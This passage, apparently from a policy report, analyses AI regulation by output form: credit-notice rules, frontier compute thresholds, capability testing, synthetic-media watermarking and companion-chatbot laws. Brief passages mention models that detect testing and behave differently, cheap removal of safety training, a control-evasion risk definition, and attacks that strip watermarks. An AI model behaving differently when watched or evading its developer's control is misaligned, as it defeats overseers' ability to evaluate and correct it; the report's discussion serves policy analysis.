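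Regulation B's ban on discouraging prospective applicants used to give these people some protection. The 2026 rule narrowed the ban to statements that show an intention to discriminate. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban no longer covers encouraging statements directed at certain groups. An advertisement shown only to selected people is such a statement, so those left out probably cannot rely on the ban. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) criticises the change for weakening protection for people who have not yet applied.

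This gives lenders an opportunity for avoision. They can have fewer refusals by steering weak candidates away before they apply, even though they cannot escape the duty to give reasons by changing the form of a tool's output. Under the official commentary, however, a lender that evaluates information about someone who is only making an enquiry, decides to decline and tells the person so has treated the enquiry as an application and owes the usual notice. A chatbot that writes "with your income, we wouldn't be able to lend to you" could therefore trigger the duty, while one that describes the lender's general requirements and lets the person draw the conclusion probably would not.

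People who accept a worse offer can also go without an explanation. If an applicant asks for $20,000 and accepts a counteroffer of $10,000, no adverse action has occurred, so ECOA does not require the lender to give reasons. The FCRA partly fills this gap. A lender that uses a consumer report to give someone materially worse terms than many other customers must normally tell them so. But the lender can meet that duty by sending every applicant a notice with their credit score, which would not mention a paragraph that a language model had written about them.

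## Compute and capability thresholds for frontier models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, apply before a model has produced anything, whereas a lender's duty to give reasons starts when it refuses someone. These laws start early because they aim to prevent irreversible disasters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

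Some precautions, such as securing model weights, must start during training because the weights could be stolen before release. Developers therefore need to know before training whether the law covers them. At that stage, they have a compute budget but no outputs or test results.

### Thresholds in the EU, California, New York and South Korea

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training begins. Since August 2026, the Commission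 has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to rebut the presumption, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep managing.

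SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and has two tiers. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. Only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation.

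New York's RAISE Act began as A6453-B, a bill whose definition of AI listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 identified developers by how much they spent on compute. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported an agreement to replace that test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the list of outputs. It closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

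South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree also uses 10^26 operations, along with other criteria.

The United States has had no federal compute threshold since President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, though members of Congress have proposed several laws on advanced AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June, and Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) covers a House bill from July. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The June and September drafts would override state AI laws, so either might displace the thresholds in California and New York.

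| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23, as an indication | generates language, or makes images or video from text |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | is a general-purpose model |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | broad training data and general output; $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | the same as California |
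| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | further criteria in the decree |

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

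Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's model exceeds both of the EU's compute thresholds but falls below the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California would not count Meta as a frontier developer based on this model alone.

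The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the total parameter count, the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With only the parameters used per token, it gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The lower figure is the better estimate, because parameters that aren't used for a token add no computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, discusses how difficult it is to make such estimates for complex designs and the need for a standard method.

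A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50% utilisation, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the lower EU threshold. But the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the developer could report 9 × 10^22 FLOP in good faith and be below the threshold.

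### A compute figure joined to an output form

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission decided that it could not list all the tasks, so it adopted an indicative test based on training compute and the form of the model's output. The model must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and it must be able to generate language (as text or speech) or to make images or video from text.

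The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators are usually narrower, but they can make almost any picture described to them. The compute threshold of 10^23 is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission's working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that its example models below 10^23 were research projects that the Act was not meant to cover.

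A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 0.6 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The test covers the second model but not the first, which is about six times larger.

To show what the output condition does, the Commission describes several specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP:

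| Model built for | Meets the two-part test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| playing chess or video games | no, wrong output | no |
| modelling weather | no, wrong output | no |
| transcribing speech | yes | no, too narrow |
| generating music with lyrics | yes | no, too narrow |

The output condition correctly excludes the chess and weather models but wrongly includes the transcription and music models, which the Commission excludes under the Act's definition. That definition would also exclude the chess and weather models, so the output condition changes none of these results, but it saves work. A weather service can see at once that its model produces no text or pictures, so it need not study what "significant generality" means. Kaplow's point about rules applies here, since a clear trigger is most useful to the many people the law does not cover.

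The condition is riskier for models whose output is dangerous but is neither language nor pictures. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 20 times the Commission's figure. But DNA is probably not "language" in the Commission's sense, and a model that only handles DNA does not perform a wide range of tasks. Evo 2 is therefore probably not a general-purpose model, and only general-purpose models can be in the systemic-risk class, however much compute went into them.

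SB 53 has the same gap. It covers only models trained on broad data and "designed for generality of output", although it lists biological weapons among the dangers. President Biden's executive order had addressed this with a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using compute. They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because three imperfect correlations link the two. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data. Lower loss generally comes with greater ability, and greater ability generally brings more danger, both because people can misuse the model for worse purposes and because more people will rely on it.

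They argue that compute is a better initial measure than the alternatives because it is easy to calculate and available before training. The cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with spending, so a threshold based on it spares small developers. They estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for a leading chip.

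They also say that developers will find compute hard to game. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model, whereas a lender can have an analyst choose the bands on its scorecard and lose almost no accuracy.

Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and take a few precautions. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. They compare this with the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million monthly users must assess their risks. They would not use compute for most other AI rules, since whether a hiring tool discriminates depends little on how much compute was used to train it.

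Part of their advice now seems out of date. They would count only the compute used in pre-training, the large first run on general data, because later tuning usually added only about 1%, and at most about 14%, in the large models that they knew of. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart with about the same amount of compute for each. The EU and California count both, which now looks like the better choice.

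### Efficiency, distillation and running time

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace has continued, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10^23 in December 2026, less than a tenth as much.

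Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Legislators may have to choose between catching dangerous models and sparing small developers.

Distillation weakens the threshold in another way. A developer trains a small "student" model on answers generated by a larger "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens. Generating text takes only the first two of the six operations, so this uses about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 4.8 × 10^22. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the student's training towards the 10^25 threshold, along with the compute used to generate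 the text unless that text is publicly available, but need not count the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher. The student's total is less than a tenth of the threshold, although its teacher is well above it.

Only compute that directly adjusts the student's own parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23, so the student would not reach that either. The guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, so they might cover a student that the company distilled from its own teacher. They would be harder to apply to a student that another company made.

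A similar gap exists for companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission generally treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Dangerous changes can take far less compute. Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. The one-third rule is only indicative. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could still act, but the person who made the change would have had no clear warning.

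Finally, training compute excludes the compute used to run a model, which engineers call inference. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. The model solved 75.7% on a limited compute budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. A training threshold treats the two results alike because they came from the same model, even though one shows more ability. The problem is greater for agents, which may call a model below the threshold thousands of times.

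### How many models cross each line

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26, including Grok 4, which Epoch estimated at about 5 × 10^26. The true counts were probably higher, since many developers do not publish their parameter or token counts.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year. A law meant for a handful of exceptional models would then cover much of the industry, including many models no longer exceptional.

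A threshold can also move with the frontier. If it were set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, one median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it assumes that a model's danger depends on how its training compute compares with that of other models. If a frontier model can help someone make a weapon in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when larger training runs have raised the threshold above it.

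A moving threshold also makes planning a little harder. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is covered if the largest run so far used 10^27. If a competitor then uses 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the developer is no longer covered. Because the largest run on record never gets smaller, the threshold can only rise, so at worst a developer will prepare for duties that later stop applying.

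SB 53 keeps a fixed compute threshold but requires the state's Department of Technology to review it each year, starting by January 2027. The department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they still describe frontier models. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets all three criteria better than a capability threshold does. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

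### Capability triggers

The EU's compute threshold is formally a proxy for capability. The AI Act applies its systemic-risk duties to models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have them. The European Commission interprets this definition as a standard that will change as models improve. If Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for the first time today, it would have to notify the Commission, but it would have a fairly strong argument that the model was no longer among the most advanced.

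The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include the forms of its input and output, such as biological sequences, so the form of a model's output can help determine whether the Act's heaviest duties apply to it. Other criteria concern the model's reach. For example, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it, although that number is a poor measure of what the model can do.

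The one-year limit in *Frontier AI Auditing* also shifts over time, but it is more precise than "the most advanced models" because a developer can compare its model's score with that of last year's leading model. It has the same weakness as the moving compute threshold, because it stops covering older models that remain just as capable.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses capability to decide what is illegal. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Acting on warning signs makes sense because a ban on superintelligence alone might apply too late. But earlier signs will also appear in a larger number of ordinary systems, and a critic writing in the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Covering too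 many systems matters more under this bill, which would ban them, than under SB 53, which would require a wrongly covered developer to write reports.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave capability thresholds to the companies. A large frontier developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds that show whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it will respond when a model reaches them. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological threat. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could help an expert create a dangerous new biological threat.

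A company's capability thresholds determine which safeguards it has promised to apply, and California can fine a large developer that breaks its own promises. The state can therefore enforce these thresholds without writing them, but companies also have a reason to promise little. A company that says it will "consider additional measures" is much harder to fine than one that commits to delaying a release.

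### From a capability to a test result

Whether a model "could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat" depends on people and laboratories as well as the model, and evaluators can't test it directly because they can't ask anyone to commit a crime. Instead, they have to break the question into parts. They might list the steps in making a pathogen, write questions about each one, and compare the model's answers with those of expert virologists. They give the model tools, let it make several attempts, and often use a version without the safety training that makes it refuse. Someone then has to decide what score counts as meaningful help.

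The first weakness is that a high score on a written test can overstate the danger. Much laboratory skill is manual, so someone may still ruin a culture after a model has explained the procedure perfectly.

Evaluators can test more directly whether a model helps novices perform a dangerous task by having them attempt a harmless version, some with the model and some without. These trials are slow, and small ones are often inconclusive. Suppose 2 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate is 5% without the model and 15% with it, but a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. A developer could truthfully report no statistically significant effect, even though the trial did not rule out a threefold increase in the success rate.

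Tests can also understate what a model can do. A failure shows only that the evaluators did not get the model to succeed with the tools and running time they had. Someone may find a better method a month after release. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Under SB 53, the developer uses its own judgment to set the cut-off. If its model scores 78 against a cut-off of 80, a great deal of the developer's money depends on those two points. The law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment and say how far outsiders took part, but it doesn't require outsiders to set the cut-off.

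Timing is a further problem in the EU, where a developer that wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk may have to do so before it finishes training the model. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of test results based on smaller models. These forecasts are more reliable for average scores than for particular skills, which can appear suddenly as models grow. Heim and Koessler cite these difficulties as a reason to keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests at the second stage, when there is a model to examine and more time to do so.

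### Whether safety depends on context

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that evaluators can determine how dangerous a model is by examining it. They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to look at a document, in exactly the words a real colleague might use. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write any email usable for phishing would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

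They conclude that defences belong mostly where the context is visible. For example, an email provider can check where a link leads and whether the sender has written to 50,000 strangers that morning. The argument seriously undermines any law that judges output by its form or wording, as well as duties to make a model "safe" in general.

The objection that harm depends on context is weaker against a compute or capability trigger. SB 53 uses compute to select the developers that must assess catastrophic risks, and those assessments can take context into account. Regulators do not have to decide whether an email is fraudulent. The Act also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which reflects the point that a model's danger depends on what it adds to what people can already do.

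Later defences also have to be more reliable against catastrophic risks. If a mail filter misses 1% of fraudulent emails, some people lose money and the bank may refund them. A 1% failure rate against engineered pathogens would be intolerable if there were many attempts. There are also fewer later defences against these risks. One is for companies that make DNA to order to screen what customers ask for, and a government could require all of them to do so whether or not a customer used AI.

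The problem of context also arises in biology, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus. A developer could give the fullest answers only to verified researchers, which would add context when the model is used. People who strongly trust screening, policing and public health to stop an attack that a model has made easier will want light duties for developers, while people who expect one failure to kill thousands will want the model tested before release.

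### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by basing coverage on the company. They argue that compute thresholds will become less and less tied to danger as developers find new ways to make models more capable, including by running them for longer. They also point out that many risks, such as the theft of a poorly guarded algorithm, come from how a company behaves across all its models, including those it uses only internally. Their $1 billion spending trigger would cover this behavior and exempt small developers.

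A spending test also changes less often than a list of models. A company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research knows the law covers it and does not need to recalculate each time it distils or retunes a model. Regulators could look at the company's security, staff and decision-making as a whole, much as financial supervisors examine a bank instead of each loan.

The revenue test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is a step in this direction, but revenue is a poor substitute for spending. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a plan for catastrophic risk and could not be fined under the transparency rules. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar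 year. A company whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

A spending trigger would catch both of those companies, but it has the opposite weakness to a compute trigger. DeepSeek put the chip rental cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. If a company with modest spending can produce a dangerous model, a $1 billion trigger will miss it, though a capability trigger might catch it. Companies could also divide their research among partners to stay below the threshold, unless the law counted affiliates' spending, as SB 53 counts their revenue.

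A law could cover both any company that spends more than $1 billion and any model that passes a capability test. Someone would then have to test the models of companies that spend less. Those companies are the least able to pay for testing, and the regulator may not know which of them to ask.

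## Rules for synthetic media and chatbots

Some harms come from the form of an output. An employee may transfer money because a caller uses a clone of her manager's voice, and a lonely teenager may come to believe that a chatbot cares about him because it writes like a person. Both are mistaken about what they are hearing or whom they are talking to, so a rule on realistic media or human-like conversation regulates the feature that misleads them. Rules about scores address harm less directly, since a score does an applicant no harm until an employer acts on it.

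### Which outputs need a mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has two rules for synthetic media. The first requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The rule applies whatever the content, so a picture of a dragon needs a mark just as a forged picture of a minister does.

The second rule requires whoever uses the system to add a visible label. It covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The dragon therefore needs no label. The rule also covers AI-generated text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026) mentions an exception for content under human review or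 editorial control, so a news article needs no label if an editor has checked it and taken responsibility for it.

A rule requiring hidden marks can cover more content than it needs to because viewers never notice the marks. If every synthetic picture carried a visible label, people would soon learn to ignore labels, which is a good reason to reserve visible ones for content likely to deceive.

Both rules have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Independent experts drew up a code of practice on how to comply, which the Commission published in June. The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for companies that need to show they comply (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*,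 2026).

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on the same day. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it applies to generative services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the Act's definition includes systems that generate text, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio. The Act therefore doesn't require a company to mark the output of a text-only chatbot, even if a seller uses it to generate 500 fake product reviews.

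China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, sort algorithms by output into five types: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise what people see, rank or select items, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions. Most duties apply to all five, but a few address harms specific to one type. For example, people can switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms that dispatch delivery riders must protect the riders' pay and rest.

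Separate Chinese rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might confuse the public. The cases they list include dialogue that imitates a person, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, add detailed instructions. For instance, text needs a visible notice at the beginning, middle or end, and generated files need a hidden record in their metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file.

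Chinese platforms must then look for that record. They label a file "AI-generated" if they find it, "possibly" AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and "suspected" if they detect other traces. This grading is more informative than a yes or no because viewers can see how strong the evidence is. A user can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

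| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | hidden mark; visible label on deepfakes | hidden mark; visible label if the user wants one | hidden mark; visible label where people might be confused |
| Text | hidden mark; visible label on some text of public interest | no duty | hidden mark in files; visible label where people might be confused |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |

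### From a generated image to a warning

California's law shows what a marking duty involves in practice:

1. When someone generates an image, the provider embeds a hidden disclosure with its own name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier.
2. The provider offers the user a visible label as well. Under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, this label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible.
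3. Anyone who later doubts the image can submit it to the provider's free detection tool, which reports whether that provider's system made or altered it.
4. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for such data in what people upload and let viewers see it.

The second step will not stop a fraudster, who will decline the label. The third works only if someone is suspicious and guesses the right company, since each tool has to recognise only its own provider's images. Most of the law's practical value therefore depends on the platforms. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that the legislature added the platforms' duties in October 2025 and postponed the start of the providers' duties by seven months.

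Providers have two main ways to hide a mark in an image. They can write it into the metadata with a digital signature that exposes tampering, but a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata. They can also put a watermark in the picture itself. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million colour values, and software can shift many of them slightly in a pattern that a detector recognises but people can't see.

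Text offers much less room. People copy it without any file, so metadata disappears at once, and nobody can shift a word slightly. The usual method, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, is to influence which words the model chooses. Before each token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. With lists of equal size, a detector that knows the key counts the green tokens G among all T tokens and calculates:

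z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green, so z should be close to 0. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30/7.07 = 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. A 40-token message with the same 65% share has 26 green tokens and a z of only 1.9, and about one unmarked message in 25 would score that high. A teacher or platform that relied on that result would falsely accuse many people.

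Editing weakens the mark quickly. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens at random, the detector can recognise the pattern only where a token and the one before it both survive, which is a quarter of the positions. The expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 107.5, and about one unmarked text in six has at least that many. Some text cannot hold much of a mark even before editing. A model completing "the capital of France is" has only one sensible choice, whether that token is green or not, and computer code has many such places.

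A watermark can still be detected in edited text if the text is long enough. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) reports that after people had heavily paraphrased marked text, detectors needed an average of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, to recognise it with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A student's essay might be that long, but not a review or a message. California's choice to leave out text is easier to defend because marks are hard to detect in short, edited text than because text deceives fewer people.

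Image watermarks usually survive cropping and compression, but they are less reliable against someone determined to remove them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither knowledge of the watermark nor access to its detector. After the attack, the best detection rate among the schemes tested was 43%. Disclosure can also fail without an attack. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a synthetic video with its provenance data intact to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice.

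A mark is fairly good evidence that content is synthetic, though forgers can add false marks to real photographs. A missing mark is very weak evidence that content is real, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off the marking, and the people the rules most need to catch are the most likely to do so. The rules will probably work better against honest mistakes, such as sharing a synthetic video in the belief that it is real.

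### Companions and customer-service bots

Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make clear that people are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Some American states also regulate what happens during the conversation.

Governor Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, on 29 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the act covers AI systems that are open to the public and "primarily" simulate human conversation. Operators must disclose that the service is AI, estimate users' ages, and have a protocol for users who mention suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take technically feasible measures to prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

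A law triggered by conversation alone would cover an airline's booking assistant, so legislators have to exclude most ordinary bots. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) had 11 exclusions in the version that the House passed in April, before the Senate amended it. Some depended on purpose. For example, the bill exempted bots designed primarily for shopping or customer service, and bots that a business used only internally. Others depended on capability. A bot for one narrow topic was exempt only if it could not produce sexually explicit output or maintain a dialogue about self-harm.

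California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first attempts to regulate chatbots that simulate human relationships, according to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026). It uses a narrower definition, under which a "companion chatbot" gives adaptive, human-like responses and can also meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes bots that a company uses only for customer service, business operations or similar tasks.

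| Bot | California | Colorado, as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app with a character that remembers the user | covered | covered |
| General-purpose assistant | probably covered | probably covered |
| Airline's customer-service bot | not covered if it does only that | not covered |
| Game character that discusses only the game | not covered if it cannot discuss self-harm or sex | not covered |

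All four bots could run on the same model and write equally human-like sentences. The form of their output puts them in the same group, and purpose and capability then separate the companion from the airline's bot. The same product can be classified differently depending on whether a law says "primarily" or "only". If a shop gives its customer-service bot a name, a memory and a habit of asking about the customer's day, the bot may no longer be "only" for customer service in California but might still be "primarily" for customer service in Colorado.

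The House version would also have exempted a shop's bot even if it could hold a conversation about self-harm, while a recipe bot would have been exempt only if it could not. That makes sense if people rarely confide in a shop's bot, but a distressed customer would have gotten no referral to a crisis line.

The House version of Colorado's bill treated each unlawful output as a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty, so 100 unlawful messages could have cost an operator $500,000. It also required a disclosure at the start of the first interaction each day, whenever a user asked, and either constantly on screen or every three hours.

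Notices like these address the harm of mistaking a machine for a person, but they do much less about emotional dependence, because people can become attached to something they know is artificial. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, already displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. According to his mother's lawsuit, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, still became dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character before he killed himself in 2024. The restrictions on what a bot may write to a minor address this harm more directly, but they are harder to defend under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the US.

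### The free-speech objection

xAI made a detailed version of the objection in April 2026, when it sued over Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI. The argument in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has four steps:

1. **Output is speech.** A conversation with xAI's chatbot, Grok, resembles one with a knowledgeable person, and its answers communicate ideas as books do. Even if a machine has no rights, its users have a right to receive information. Developers also express their own values when they decide how to train a model.
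2. **A rule that sorts by output is a rule about content.** The 2024 law imposed duties when output affected decisions about jobs or loans but not when it concerned protein folding. Officials would have to examine what the system produced to find a violation.
3. **Rules about content are presumptively unconstitutional.** A state can save one only by showing that it is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest.
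4. **The law fails that test** because it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

The fourth step makes the objection matter well beyond Colorado, because almost every rule has both faults. If the first three steps are right, those faults can make a law unconstitutional, and few bright-line rules about output would be safe.

The first step was at issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Setzer's mother. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) describes her claims, which included product liability and negligent design, and the defendants' reply that the First Amendment protected what users received. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together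 by an LLM are speech". The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will decide the question in that case.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a counter-argument to the judge's doubt. If output were unprotected, the argument goes, a government could forbid chatbots to recognise more than two genders. Users have some interest in preventing that, whether or not the model is a speaker. The first step is probably sound for much text and many images, at least as a claim about users.

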